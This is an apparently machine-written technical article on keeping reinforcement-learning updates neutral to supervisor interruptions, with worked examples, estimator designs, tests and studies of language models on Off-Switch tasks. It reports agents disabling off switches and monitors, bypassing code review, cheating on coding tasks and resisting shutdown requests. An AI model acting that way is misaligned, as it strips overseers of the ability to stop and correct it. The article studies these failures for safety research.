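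T-PPO trains its critic only on finished responses, using their actual scores rather than the critic's own estimates. On Qwen2.5-32B, T-PPO scored 62 on AIME 2024, compared with 50 for DAPO and 60 for VAPO, an earlier PPO-based method. It also cut training time by about 60% relative to the previous best. These systems differ in more than the critic, so the 12-point lead over DAPO does not measure what a critic adds.

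T-PPO's pauses are also easier to handle than interruptions. An unfinished response resumes in the next round, so the critic is eventually trained on the endings of nearly all responses. When a supervisor stops a run for good, the critic is never trained on how it would have ended. In the failing-run example, the risky action gets a reward of 10 in every finished run, so a critic trained only on those runs would predict 10 for the stopped runs too. The gradient toward the risky action would then be $+3$, worse than the $+2.67$ from joint masking.

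*PVPO* (2025) notes that a critic is typically as large as the policy, and Mishra and colleagues say that adding one doubles memory and compute. Warming up the critic also takes extra runs. A team that chose GRPO to avoid these demands would lose most of that advantage by adding a critic to handle a few interrupted runs.

A critic also has benefits beyond handling interruptions. *Learning Without Critics?* (2025) tested GRPO on standard control problems and found that no critic-free baseline matched PPO's learned value function on long tasks. The critic-free methods did best where failure ends the episode early, because the endings separate good runs from bad ones. They did poorly on HalfCheetah, which has no such endings. Off switches need particular care here because a method that learns mainly from early endings will also learn from the ones a supervisor causes. A team that wants to stay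 critic-free can use extra computation to estimate the missing value, by letting copies of a stopped run continue from where it was cut.

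## Estimating what the interrupted episode would have earned

A program can often finish an interrupted episode in a copy of the environment, where the agent's actions don't affect the real world. The episode then has its own score, so the update doesn't need a critic to estimate the missing reward.

### Moving the agent into a simulation

*Enter the Matrix* builds this idea into the off switch. Pressing the button halts the robot and gives the operator remote control. At the same moment, the robot's software starts receiving sensor data from a virtual copy of its surroundings and sending commands to a virtual body. The agent continues the task in the simulation and keeps earning reward, so its training data contain no loss of reward to associate with the button.

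Handing control back is harder because the operator may have left the robot far from its work. If the agent loses reward on the way back, it can learn to associate that loss with the interruption. Riedl and Harrison therefore run two copies of the agent. One copy, with learning switched off, drives the real robot back to work. The other stays in the simulation and keeps learning until the real robot reaches a state that gives the highest reward the agent has received. The program then transfers the simulated copy's learned values to the robot and ends the simulation.

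The method was tested on a small grid where a Q-learning agent earned 10 for each step in one blue cell and −1 for each step elsewhere. A simulated person walked around the grid and sometimes pressed a button, which sent the agent away from the blue cell in a random direction. The agent could also walk to the button and disable it. Training lasted 10,000 trials of 1,000 steps each.

| Condition | Reward per trial | Agent disables the button |
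|---|---|---|
| No interruptions | 9,967 | No |
| Interruptions only after training | 5,655 | No |
| Interruptions during training | 9,945 | Yes |
| Simulation, two-phase return | 9,967 | No |
| Simulation, immediate return | 9,758 | No |

The reward with the two-phase return includes simulated earnings, since the real robot spent 263 steps away from the blue cell. When the researchers moved the button by one cell and removed the penalty for being elsewhere, the agent with immediate return disabled the button every time, even though immediate return looks safe in this table. The agent with the two-phase return still left the button alone.

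It is surprising that a Q-learning agent learned to disable the button, because Q-learning can ignore forced moves if the program updates the value of the executed action. The program probably attributed the results of forced moves to the actions the agent had chosen.

A policy-gradient program can handle the return of control more simply by finishing the simulated episode, using its score for the actions before the stop, and starting a new segment of data when the operator hands back the robot. The simulation has to give about as much reward as reality, though, or it distorts learning as an inaccurate critic does. Riedl and Harrison also assume that the agent can't inspect or change the code that reroutes its sensors, and they offer no guarantee if it can.

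### Restoring a saved state

When a language model is writing an answer, the copy can be exact because the state is the text so far, and the program only has to feed that text back to the model. *Dataset Reset Policy Optimization for RLHF* (2024) points out that most reinforcement learning theory assumes an agent always starts from the beginning, and that text generation is an important exception.

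A snapshot of a coding agent's work also has to include the files it changed and the packages it installed. *SPROUT* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) runs each attempt in its own small virtual machine and saves all disk changes and the conversation so far after every turn. It forbids background processes, so nothing the agent started is still running when a turn ends, and the snapshot can leave out the machine's memory. *Where to Learn and How Far to Roll Out* (Chai, Kong and colleagues, 2026) trains agents that operate graphical interfaces, where part of the state is in the browser's memory, so its snapshots also include the running processes. Restoring a snapshot took about 3 seconds, while replaying the first ten actions took 15.7 seconds on one benchmark and 11.3 on the other. A replay can also diverge from the original run if a page loads at a different speed. *DeltaBox* (2026) restores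 a snapshot in milliseconds when a frozen copy is still in memory, and can start many copies from one point in the middle of a run.

These systems save states so that agents can practise from useful points, not to handle interruptions. A training step on long coding tasks took 2.28 hours with SPROUT, compared with 3.77 hours with ordinary GRPO. But after a failure, SPROUT has the model review the test results and use them to write the first turn of the new attempt, which would bias a counterfactual estimate. Without this hint, the share of tasks that GPT-5.6 Luna solved on the DeepSWE benchmark fell from 85.8% to 49.6%. A stopped run that continued with such help would score too high, and training would teach the agent to seek stops. The policy should generate the continuation without help and with no trace of the stop in its context.

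Saved states also let the program estimate what a vetoed action would have earned, which an ordinary critic cannot do. The program can restore the state before the veto, carry out the rejected action in the sandbox and let the policy continue. The resulting score is a sample of $Q(s_T,a_T)$, the value of the rejected action. SPROUT takes its snapshots between turns, so after a mid-turn stop the program would restore the last snapshot and repeat the same commands.

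Some training systems already pause and resume responses to save time. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* describes how Kimi k1.5 stores unfinished responses and resumes them in a later training step. *APRIL* (2025) requests 512 responses when it needs 256 and stops generating once the first 256 are complete. According to *TAILROLL* (2026), APRIL defers the unfinished ones to later steps. A response stopped by an operator could be stored and resumed in the same way. But the policy may have changed by the time the response resumes, in which case its beginning and end would come from different policies. Finishing the response before the next update avoids this.

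*SortedRL* (2026) offers two modes for handling unfinished text. The partial mode keeps the text and the probability the model gave each token, while the on-policy mode discards the text and returns the prompt to the queue. If a program handled a supervisor's stops the second way, it would restart each stopped run until one finished without interruption. This would produce the same biased sample as dropping the stopped runs.

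### How many continuations to sample

One continuation is enough to remove the bias, and more reduce the noise. Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *VinePPO*, replace PPO's critic with the average score of $K$ continuations from a state:

$$\hat V(s_T)=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}R(\eta_k)$$

Here $\eta_k$ is a continuation sampled from the current policy. *TPPO* (2026) notes that the average estimates the same quantity a PPO critic is trained to predict. The average is unbiased for any $K$. If a stopped run had a 0.3 chance of success, the standard error with eight continuations is $\sqrt{0.3\times0.7/8}\approx0.16$. With one continuation it is 0.46, and reducing it to 0.05 takes 84 continuations. These errors average out over many stopped runs, whereas a critic that undervalues a state repeats the error each time a run is stopped there.

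In Kazemnejad and colleagues' experiments on mathematics problems, PPO's critic did little better than chance at picking the best of five possible next steps for most of training, even though its explained variance was 0.7 to 0.9, which would normally count as good. The sampled averages, with nine continuations each, were within 0.05 of a reference value 70–90% of the time, while the critic improved to 65% at best. Sampling made each training iteration take up to twice as long for a 7-billion-parameter model and up to five times as long for a 1.1-billion-parameter one. The larger model still reached PPO's best accuracy in about two thirds of the time PPO took, and the smaller one in about a third. VinePPO samples continuations at every reasoning step of every response, but a repair for interruptions needs them only where somebody stopped a run, so it should take much less computation when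 stops are rare.

GRPO needs only a final score for each run, so it can use this method. In both worked examples, finishing the stopped runs gives them their true scores and restores the correct advantages. In the failing-run example, this works only if the copy includes whatever was making those runs fail.

With GRPO, one continuation can be better than an average of eight. Suppose seven runs in a group score 1 and the supervisor stops the eighth, which had a 0.3 chance of success. If the program finishes the stopped run once, the run fails 70% of the time and gets an advantage of $-2.65$. Otherwise all the scores are equal and it gets zero. Its expected advantage is $-1.85$, the same as without a supervisor. If the program instead gives the run its exact expected score of 0.3, it is still the only run with a different score, so dividing by the standard deviation gives it $-2.65$ every time.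 Averaging removes noise from the score but makes the normalized advantage too negative. The problem disappears if the program doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

If one continuation is used as the rest of the run and its actions also enter the policy update, the agent still trains on the late steps that the stop would have removed. The whole batch then has the same distribution as one with no interruptions.

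The method fails when the run depends on something the program can't copy. The program can't unsend an email or make a customer forget the first conversation and react again. Chai and colleagues close network connections when they restore a state, and they warn that their checks don't guarantee an identical future if external services are involved. Another language model could play the customer, but its errors would then affect the estimate, much as the critic's errors do in bootstrapping.

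Even a perfect copy completes whatever the supervisor objected to. If an operator stops a coding agent that is deleting test files to make its program pass, the copy may finish deleting them and earn full reward, so the reward has to penalize the deletion itself.

### Weighting the runs that escaped

When continuing a stopped run is impossible, completed runs can sometimes stand in for it. Medical researchers have a similar problem when patients leave a study before their outcome is known, which statisticians call censoring. One solution is to count the patients who stay more heavily, in inverse proportion to their chance of staying. Kubota, Takahashi and Saito (2026), in *Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Survival Outcomes Under Censoring*, put such weights into a policy gradient. Applied to interrupted runs, the update is

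$$g=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{C_i}{G_i}\,(R_i-b)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(\tau_i),$$

where $C_i$ is 1 if run $\tau_i$ finished and 0 if somebody stopped it, and $G_i$ is the probability that it would finish. The sum is divided by the number of all runs, including the stopped ones. A run with a one-half chance of finishing appears half the time and then counts twice, so on average it counts once. The log-probability gradients therefore average to zero again, and a fixed baseline cancels.

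In the switch example, completed D runs get a weight of 2 and B runs a weight of 1. For a policy that picks each action half the time, the gradient toward D is

$$\tfrac14\cdot2\cdot2\,(8-b)-\tfrac12\cdot2\,(6-b)=+2,$$

whatever the baseline. The weights also correct the influence of late steps, which bootstrapping doesn't do. In the earlier case of a robot with a single speed setting, dropping the stopped runs and doubling the weight of the rest restores the correct total of $+0.5$.

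If a stop can happen at any step, $G_i$ is the product of the chances of getting through each step without one. *Doubly Robust Learning of Heterogeneous Survival Treatment Effects under Time-Varying Treatments* (2026) builds its censoring weights this way. With a 1% chance of a machine crash at each step, a completed 10-step run has a weight of 1.11 and a completed 80-step run has a weight of 2.23. In the earlier example, completed runs alone gave an average reward of 6.0 for an action whose true average was 7, and these weights correct the estimate to 7.

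Kubota and colleagues assume that censoring is independent of the true outcome, given the context and the action. The failing-run example completely violates this assumption because the supervisor stops every run that is about to fail, leaving no completed failures to upweight. If the program doubles the weight of the finished risky runs simply because half of the risky runs finish, it estimates the risky action's value as 10. The gradient toward that action is then $+3$, the same error as with a critic trained only on finished runs.

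Weighting could work if the supervisor let some failing runs continue at random and recorded the probability of doing so. Suppose a monitor detects every run that is about to fail but stops only 80% of them. Each failure that gets through then has a weight of 5 and each success a weight of 1, and the weighted average for the risky action is 5, its correct value. The log has to include the monitor's judgment of every run, even those that finish. If it records only that 60% of risky runs finish, the program gives each finished run a weight of 1.67 and estimates the action's value at 8.3. An automated monitor can log its stopping probabilities, but a person usually can't say how likely they were to press the button, so the program would have to estimate that probability with another model, which could be wrong.

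The probability of finishing, $G$, must also stay above zero, an explicit assumption in *Q-learning with censored data* (2012). Values close to zero are nearly as bad in practice because they inflate the variance. In Kubota and colleagues' variance formula, the term that depends on censoring is $S/G-S^2$, where $S$ is the chance of a good outcome. With $S=0.5$, lowering $G$ from 1 to 0.1 raises this term from 0.25 to 4.75, a factor of 19. Small groups may also contain no completed runs. If the supervisor stops 90% of D runs, a group with four of them has no completed D run 66% of the time, and any D run that does finish has a weight of 10.

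Kubota and colleagues' second estimator adds a model that predicts outcomes, which reduces the variance. It works even if either the outcome model or the recorded action probabilities are wrong, but it requires correct censoring probabilities. Their experiments used logged data about single decisions. Nobody appears to have tried the weights on an agent that could learn to avoid its supervisor.

### Paying the agent for the loss

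A designer can also leave the stopped run as it is and pay the agent for what it lost. Stuart Armstrong proposed this in 2010 under the name utility indifference. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, give a general form for an agent that switches from reward $R$ to reward $R'$. At the switch, the agent receives a one-time correction:

$$C=V^*(R)-V(R')$$

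The first term is the most the agent could still have earned under the old reward, and the second is what it now expects to earn under the new one. With this correction, the agent provably behaves optimally for $R$ before the switch and for $R'$ afterward. A shutdown leaves nothing more to earn, so the second term is zero and the agent receives the whole value of continuing. In the switch example, it gets 9 at $c$, so the direct route is worth 8 in every run.

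The correction can also subtract reward. In Armstrong and O'Rourke's example, a robot at a concert first hands out wristbands to people who seem old enough to drink and later sells drinks to anyone wearing one. If it maximizes the sum of both rewards, it gives everybody a wristband, for an average reward of 0.99 per person instead of about 0.50. Subtracting the expected drink-sales reward when the robot changes jobs removes the incentive to give everybody a wristband.

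Bootstrapping is compensation of this kind, applied inside the training code using a critic's estimate as the amount. Safe Sarsa is another example, for which Armstrong and O'Rourke derive a correction equal to the difference between the value of the action the agent would have chosen and the value of the forced action, scaled by the learning rate and the discount. For Q-learning, the correction is zero.

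Choosing the right reward to compensate for an interruption is as hard as estimating the value of continuing. Riedl and Harrison rejected artificial rewards for this reason, adding that the reward must also be given in the right states. During training, $V^*$ is also the wrong amount to give. It is the value of the best possible behaviour after the stop, so a half-trained agent would receive more than it could have earned and would learn to seek interruption. A policy-gradient program should instead use the value of the current policy.

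Other objections apply even if the compensation is exact. An agent that deleted the correction from its own reward would neither gain nor lose on average, so it has no reason to keep the correction. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest changing the formula slightly to give the agent a small incentive to keep it. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) considers compensation equal to what the agent would expect to earn once it has reached the state with the button. This might not stop the agent from avoiding that state or turning itself into an agent without a button. In the switch example, the agent leaves the switch working only because disabling it lowers its reward by 2. If the detour were a shortcut worth 9, an agent with exact compensation would take it and disable the switch on the way. Every neutral update has this problem because it removes the reward for avoiding stops without adding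 one for keeping the switch working.

### Rewarding the agent as if it had refused

*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) changes the reward for every action, whether or not a stop follows. It first gives the agent the option to refuse a stop, or any other update to its goal, without penalty. A critic learns to predict what each action would be worth under the original reward if the agent refused. The agent then receives this prediction as its entire reward for the action, plus a small bonus $\delta$ if it chose to accept. The agent maximizes only this immediate reward, which a later shutdown does not reduce.

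| Choice in the switch example | Original return | New reward |
|---|---|---|
| Direct route, refuse stops | 8 | 8 |
| Direct route, accept stops | 3.5 | $8+\delta$ |
| Detour, refuse stops | 6 | 6 |
| Detour, accept stops | 6 | $6+\delta$ |

The best choice is now to take the direct route and accept a stop. The option to refuse is needed because the 8 comes from it. If the critic could only predict what happens when stops take effect, it would give the direct route 3.5 and the agent would still prefer the detour. The bonus also doesn't encourage the agent to provoke a stop, since it depends on the agent's willingness to accept one, whether or not a signal arrives.

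Hudson proves that an agent with this reward has no incentive to accept a loss to prevent updates, and that it performs as well as the original agent until the first update request. The proofs assume exact predictions, an original reward that doesn't depend on the agent's own goal, and a world that responds to the agent's actions but not to its goal. Training has to supply evidence about what happens after a refusal. Runs in which no signal arrives can train both predictions, because accepting and refusing then lead to the same result. If a signal always arrives at $c$, training has to let some refusals take effect.

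The first experiment extended the Off-Switch grid. On the way to the goal, the agent crossed two tiles that each shut it down with probability 0.9. One represented an authorized stop, which the agent should accept, and the other an unauthorized stop, which it was allowed to disable. Each of 64 training runs began with 512 episodes of demonstrated routes, followed by 1,024 episodes in which the agent chose its own. With the transformed reward, agents accepted the authorized shutdown in 89% of final tests, or 92% when the other tile was already off, which is nearly every time it occurred. Standard actor-critic agents, which could also refuse, accepted it in 6% and 8% of tests. Agents that could not refuse disabled the authorized stop in 62.5% and 80% of tests, so removing the option to refuse mostly led agents to resist by pressing the button that disabled the stop.

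In the second experiment, picking certain fruit under supervision triggered an update that changed the agent's goal. Agents that could not refuse learned to avoid supervised fruit, picking less than one on average in 32 steps, while standard agents picked about eight and refused the updates. With the transformed reward, agents accepted 95–98% of updates. A large reward for each accepted update worked about as well when fruit was plentiful, but acceptance fell to 74% when fruit was scarce. Agents given this large reward also tended to ignore nearby ripe fruit and look for supervised fruit that would trigger the update.

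Hudson also tested three language models on 64 coding tasks that they could pass only by cheating, with a monitor that would shut them down for it. When the models had the option to disable the monitor, they did so 73% of the time. A prompt based on the transformation lowered this to 1%. However, that prompt told the models to act as though they would disable the monitor without actually disabling it. The result shows that they followed an instruction, but it is little evidence of what training on the transformed reward would teach them.

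Because the whole reward is a prediction, an inaccurate critic distorts learning in every run, even uninterrupted ones. The critic might also become more accurate by steering the agent toward actions whose results are easy to predict. Hudson proposes having two critics compete in a zero-sum game, so that neither gains from influencing the agent's choice of action. Another version of the transformation, for agents that build other agents, penalizes creating agents that resist updates, but the designer has to know which actions create them.

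The transformation discourages the agent from disabling a switch only if doing so lowers the reward it earns. If the button were on the direct route and pressing it took no extra time, both choices would earn the same reward. Hudson therefore recommends designing the update channel so that disrupting it always lowers the agent's reward at least slightly.

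## Choosing a repair and checking that it worked

Hudson's transformation replaces the agent's reward, while the other methods keep it and change how the training program scores or uses an interrupted run. Four facts about the training setup mostly determine which method will work. Before choosing one, the team has to decide which stops the agent should ignore, and the program has to record why each run ended.

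### Four questions

1. Does the interruption end the run or take it over? In a takeover, cut the agent's return where the supervisor's control begins, mask the supervisor's actions, and start a new segment at handback. The cut return then needs completing just as if the run had stopped for good. If a person vetoed a proposed action, the missing number is the value of that action, which an ordinary critic can't supply.
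2. Can the program restore the state at the stop? If so, let the current policy finish the run in a copy and use that score. This works with or without a critic, and also when the supervisor had a reason to stop, provided that the copy contains whatever the supervisor reacted to.
3. Does the supervisor stop at random, or because of what they see? If the stops are random, or depend only on things the critic also observes, finished runs can show what the stopped ones would have earned. If the supervisor sees trouble that the critic can't, give the critic that information and let some of the flagged runs continue. If almost every stopped run was going to fail anyway, score it as a failure.
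4. Is there a critic? If so, add its value at the stop. A GRPO program can instead weight the finished runs by the inverse of their chance of finishing, if it knows that chance. Joint masking is the fallback, and it is reasonable only if the stops have nothing to do with how the run would have turned out, given the agent's action.

If none of these options fits, the team needs more data, usually from uninterrupted runs. The choice matters less when interruptions are very rare.

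The table gives each method's gradient in the two worked examples, for a policy that picks each action half the time. These are hand calculations, not experimental results.

| Method | Switch example, toward D (correct: +2) | Failing-run example, toward the risky action (correct: −2) | What it needs | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | −2.5 | −2 | Nothing | Agent avoids stops that cost reward and seeks stops that save it |
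| Masking forced actions only | −2.5 | −2 | A record of who chose each action | Same as no repair |
| Actor-only masking | +0.5 | +1.33 | A flag on stopped runs | Agent avoids random stops, but takes risks if the supervisor stops the failures |
| Joint masking, or filling in the group mean | +1.78 | +2.67 | Stops unrelated to the outcome, given the action | Agent takes risks if the supervisor stops the failures |
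| Critic's value at the stop | +2 | −2, +0.5 or +3, depending on the critic | Accurate values where stops happen | Agent avoids stops if the value is too low, seeks them if it is too high |
| Finishing the run in a copy | +2 | −2 | A state the program can restore | Agent avoids stops if the copy pays too little, seeks them if it pays too much |
| Weighting finished runs | +2 | −2 if some failures get through at known odds, +3 if none do | The chance of finishing, which must be above zero | Agent takes risks whose failures never finish; rare finishers add noise |
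| Rewarding the agent as if it had refused the stop | +2 | −2 | Accurate predictions of what follows a refusal | Prediction errors distort every run, stopped or not |

In the failing-run example, the value a critic gives a stopped run depends on its inputs and training data. If its inputs reveal the coming failure, it gives the run 0, which is correct. If it trained only on finished runs, it gives 10. Even a critic that has learned the risky action's correct average of 5 makes that action look better than the safe one, which scores 7. Half the risky runs finish and score 10, and the other half are stopped and score 5, so the risky action averages 7.5.

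Doing nothing gives the correct answer in the failing-run example, and joint masking comes close in the switch example. A team that tests a repair on only one of these examples could easily adopt the wrong method.

### Testing the estimator on a known answer

A large training run is a poor test of whether an update is correct. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues found in *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients* (2018) that the gradient estimates of deep policy-gradient methods correlated poorly with the true gradient, and that the critic networks failed to fit the true values. An extra error from interruptions would be hard to spot among these existing errors.

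The two worked examples are small enough to use as software tests. Each has only three kinds of run, so a test can give the update code a batch of eight in the exact proportions: two finished runs of the action that risks a stop, two stopped runs of the same action, and four runs of the alternative. The gradient averaged over the batch should be +2 in the switch example and −2 in the failing-run example. If the code divides by the group's standard deviation, the failing-run figure becomes −0.54. If the runs are sampled instead, a correct update has a standard error of about 0.22 in the failing-run example after 1,000 runs, which is small enough to distinguish −2 from any of the wrong answers in the table.

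The next test should use a neural network, and the Off-Switch grid suits this because the right behaviour is known. The unrepaired algorithm should be tested first. If it learns to press the button, as A2C did in 2017, the same algorithm with the repair should learn not to press it. If the unrepaired version never presses the button, the test can't show that the repair works.

### Varying the interruption rate

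The definition of a neutral update suggests a direct check. Freeze the policy, collect data at several interruption rates, measure the average push on each action without applying it, and see whether it changes. In the switch example, the gradients toward D would be:

| Treatment of stopped runs | No stops | 25% of D runs stopped | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct bootstrapping | +2 | +2 | +2 | +2 |
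| Joint masking | +2 | +1.96 | +1.78 | +0.66 |
| Value of the reset observation | +2 | +1.43 | +0.67 | −1.27 |
| Actor-only masking | +2 | +1.68 | +0.5 | −4.63 |
| Return repaired, critic counts stops as endings | +2 | +1.44 | −0.25 | −5.29 |
| No repair | +2 | −0.25 | −2.5 | −6.1 |

Four of the five faulty treatments still favor D when the supervisor stops a quarter of the D runs, so the check has to include high interruption rates.

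The critic should train to convergence at each rate before anyone measures the push. A critic carried over from uninterrupted training would still output 9 at $c$, so a program that counts stops as endings in the critic's targets would pass the check, and its error would appear only after the critic had learned from those targets. The push should also be averaged per visit to a state, because the agent visits the states beyond a stop less often even when bootstrapping is correct.

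Testing with coin-flip stops can't reveal selection bias, because that bias arises when stops depend on how the run is going. In the failing-run example, joint masking gives the correct −2 when the supervisor catches no failures, but +2.67 when they catch all of them. The check therefore needs a second sweep that uses the real supervisor's rule for stopping runs.

For language models, a version that needs less compute can reuse finished runs. The program cuts some of them where the supervisor's rule would have interrupted, applies the repair, and compares the advantages of the actions before each cut with their advantages in the uncut runs. As with a live supervisor, the rule may use only what had happened by the time of the cut.

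### Comparing the critic with finished runs

A bootstrapping program also needs the check described earlier, which compares the critic's values at likely stopping points with how the runs turn out. To collect the data, the supervisor can watch a random sample of runs in a sandbox and mark where they would have interrupted, but let the runs continue.

The tolerable error depends on how much reward the agent loses by avoiding a stop. Suppose avoiding the supervisor lowers a coding agent's success rate by 2 percentage points, and the supervisor stops half the runs that don't avoid them. Training then teaches avoidance if the critic's value estimate at a stop is too low by more than $0.02/0.5 = 0.04$. With rewards of 0 or 1 and success about half the time, measuring the error to within a standard error of 0.02 takes about 625 marked runs. One continuation from each of many stops is better than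 many continuations from a few. The team should also compare the errors separately for each kind of approach, because a critic that gives every approach the same value can be right on average but wrong for each kind.

Late stops need a separate comparison because the critic may be less accurate there. Kazemnejad and colleagues checked a PPO critic against a reference of 256 continuations per state and found that its errors grew as the reasoning went on. They suggest that early steps resemble the training data more closely.

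*TPPO* adds a harder test, which checks whether the critic's value changes in the right direction. When reward comes only at the end, the update from a stopped run depends on whether the critic's value rose or fell before the stop. Between neighbouring checkpoints in a response, an ordinary PPO critic agreed with sampled continuations about the direction 50.34% of the time early in training and 45.91% at the end, no better than chance. In a comparison with the policy held fixed, the paper's redesigned critic agreed 52.7% of the time, compared with 50.7% for a standard critic with the same loss. PPO with the redesigned critic still scored 7.0 and 8.4 points higher on mathematics for two sizes of Qwen3 model, so good task results are weak evidence that a critic can value interrupted runs accurately.

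### What to log during training

An update that passes these checks at the start may not stay neutral, because the policy, the critic and perhaps the supervisor's habits change during training. Three quantities are easy to log: the share of runs that somebody stops, the average reward over all runs, and the average reward over completed runs. A fourth, the average reward over a few randomly chosen runs that nobody may stop, takes more effort to measure but is the most informative.

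The next table shows how these quantities change in the worked examples. In the first four rows, the policy starts by picking each action half the time and ends by always picking one of them. The last row uses the robot that can pass close to the shelf, with a critic that outputs 12 where the correct value is 9.

| What training does | Runs stopped | Reward, all runs | Reward, completed runs | Reward, exempt runs |
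|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learns the direct route (correct) | 25% → 50% | 4.75 → 3.5 | 6.67 → 8 | 7 → 8 |
| Learns to disable the switch (avoidance) | 25% → 0% | 4.75 → 6 | 6.67 → 6 | 7 → 6 |
| Learns the safe action (correct) | 25% → 0% | 6 → 7 | 8 → 7 | 6 → 7 |
| Learns the risky action (selection bias) | 25% → 50% | 6 → 5 | 8 → 10 | 6 → 5 |
| Learns to provoke the supervisor (seeking) | 25% → 75% | 5.75 → 1.25 | 8 → 8 | 8 → 8 |

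Only the reward on exempt runs separates correct training from avoidance and selection bias. It rises for both correctly trained agents and falls under avoidance and selection bias. The other three trends can be the same in good and bad cases. Under avoidance, stops fall, overall reward rises and reward per completed run falls. An agent that correctly learns the safe action can show the same trends, with fewer stops because it fails less. Under selection bias all three trends reverse, as they can for an agent that correctly learns the direct route, which is stopped more because it no longer disables the switch.

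When an agent learns to seek interruption, stops become more common while the reward on completed and exempt runs stays flat. In this example, the repaired scores, which include the critic's value, rise from 8.75 to 10.25 even though the robot is no better at its task.

The agent must not be able to tell which runs are exempt. Leike and colleagues give a similar warning about their hidden score for the Off-Switch grid, which counts reward only on uninterrupted episodes. The score can fail if the agent knows in advance whether it will be interrupted, and training on it can introduce a bias. If exempt runs are too dangerous even in a sandbox, the team can at least count how often the agent touches the switch, the monitor or the process that delivers the stop.

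### Language-model agents on the Off-Switch grid

Two 2026 studies placed language models in a text version of the Off-Switch grid. Both score uninterrupted behaviour, where the direct route earns 42 and the detour over the button earns 38.

| Study | Model | Condition | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallego | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Fixed prompt | 38 |
| | | Prompt to reason step by step | 38 |
| | | Reflection on reward | 38 |
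| | | Reflection on danger warnings | 42 |
| | Gemini 3 Flash | The same four conditions, in order | 14, 13, 14, 14 |
| Çağatan and Zhao | GPT-4.1-mini | No goal or rewards described | −45.92 |
| | GPT-5-mini | Same | −17.77 |
| | Qwen3-235B-Instruct | Same | 30.41 |
| | Qwen3-235B-Thinking | Same | 41.27 |

Gallego ran three rounds of three episodes with three random seeds, and the table gives medians. The model wrote its whole plan at once, and only a written list of rules carried over between rounds. Claude's scores did not vary between seeds in any condition. Gemini's varied widely, and it reached 42 only in its best seed with warnings. A warning appeared whenever the agent stepped on the button, so Claude received a direct signal about the forbidden act. Its rules came to describe the button as a hazard and the interruption tile as safe. Claude thus learned to avoid one particular button,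 which leaves open how it would treat a different off switch.

The same study included a software-deployment version, in which a code review halts the deployment half the time and the agent can bypass the review. With a fixed or step-by-step prompt, both models bypassed it in five out of five episodes. With danger warnings, neither model did by the third round.

Çağatan and Zhao ran 100 episodes over five seeds with a limit of 50 steps. The models' low scores mostly reflect poor navigation. GPT-4.1-mini scored exactly −50 in every episode on two seeds, the score for never reaching the goal. Qwen3-235B-Thinking averaged a reward of −1.64 when interruptions counted, close to the −4 expected from an agent that takes the direct route and gets stopped half the time. An agent indifferent to interruption would score about the same, but Qwen3-235B-Thinking had misread the tile.

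Neither study shows that reward for avoiding interruption caused a model's behaviour. Gallego's models had fixed weights, so nothing in the experiment trained Claude to take the detour. Claude may have worked out the route from the description of the grid, or the tendency may have come from earlier training. Çağatan and Zhao trained with GRPO, but on four other grids.

A short search found no 2025 or 2026 study that trains a language model under real interruptions and tests bootstrapping, masking or finished copies as the repair. *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?* (2025) interrupts models mid-reasoning and measures how well they then perform, but it does not train them.

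The closest training experiment changes the reward instead of the estimator. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) place an agent in the same situation 32 times and shrink its reward for repeating a run length it has already chosen. The agent can't remember its earlier choices, so its best policy is to pick a length at random and then do as well as it can within that length. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), a philosophical review, calls such an agent neutral because it is equally likely to bring about each available length. A neutral update is different because it lets the agent prefer one length if the task rewards that length more.

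In the later version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, the researchers trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B this way with a critic-free policy gradient. They then offered the models a chance to make a later shutdown more likely in exchange for a lower score at any given run length. The average probability of accepting fell from 0.62 before training to 0.30 afterward for Qwen, and from 0.42 to 0.23 for Llama. Llama also became reluctant to influence shutdown when doing so would have improved its score at every length. The models chose among written options, and nobody cut a run short during training, so the experiment doesn't test how an interrupted return affects a policy gradient.

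### What a neutral update leaves in place

Those starting probabilities of 0.62 and 0.42 belong to models that had not yet received the special training. A neutral update would not undo such a tendency, because it only stops interruptions from adding to it. Suppose the model in the switch example already disables the switch in 99% of runs. The correct gradient still favors the direct route, but the push on the log-odds of choosing it is $2p(1-p)$, which is 0.02 here, compared with 0.5 at even odds. With GRPO, 92% of groups of eight would contain no direct run. Every run in those groups would score 6, so the model would learn nothing from them.

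*ShutdownMod* found that current models mostly stop when asked. Across seven models, 0.8% of responses didn't comply on one set of coding tasks, 3.6% on a set of command-line tasks and 1.4% on recorded developer sessions. The highest rate was 11.7%, for Qwen 3.8 27B on the command-line tasks. The models could check a signature to confirm that a request was genuine, and some carried on even after confirming it. Without the signature check, Qwen's rate rose to 47.5% and Claude Fable 5's rose from 0% to 23%, so doubt about who sent the request explains part of the resistance. The study measures responses to a request that has already arrived, so it would miss an agent that keeps the request from being sent.

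Persistence learned on other tasks is another likely source. In 12% to 26% of the non-compliant responses, depending on the dataset, the model's stated reason was that the task came first. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* traced Gemini 2.5 Pro's resistance to shutdown in one environment to a misguided attempt to finish what the model took to be its main goal. The model stopped resisting when told in the prompt that complying with shutdown took priority. A model could learn that kind of persistence from thousands of uninterrupted tasks, which a repair applied only to interrupted runs would not change.

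There is also a theoretical reason to doubt that good behaviour in training will carry over. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) considers an agent in a new situation from which it can't return to any state it saw in training. If shutting down is best there under one reward function, swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for a state the agent can keep revisiting gives another function under which avoiding shutdown is best. Both functions assign the same rewards to the training states, so both are equally consistent with training. The argument assumes that the agent acts optimally for some reward function consistent with its training, which language models may not do.

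Finally, a neutral update gives the agent no reason to keep its off switch working, so where disabling the switch doesn't reduce reward, the agent will keep whatever habit it already has. To change that habit, training has to penalize disabling the switch, including in runs where nobody was going to use it.
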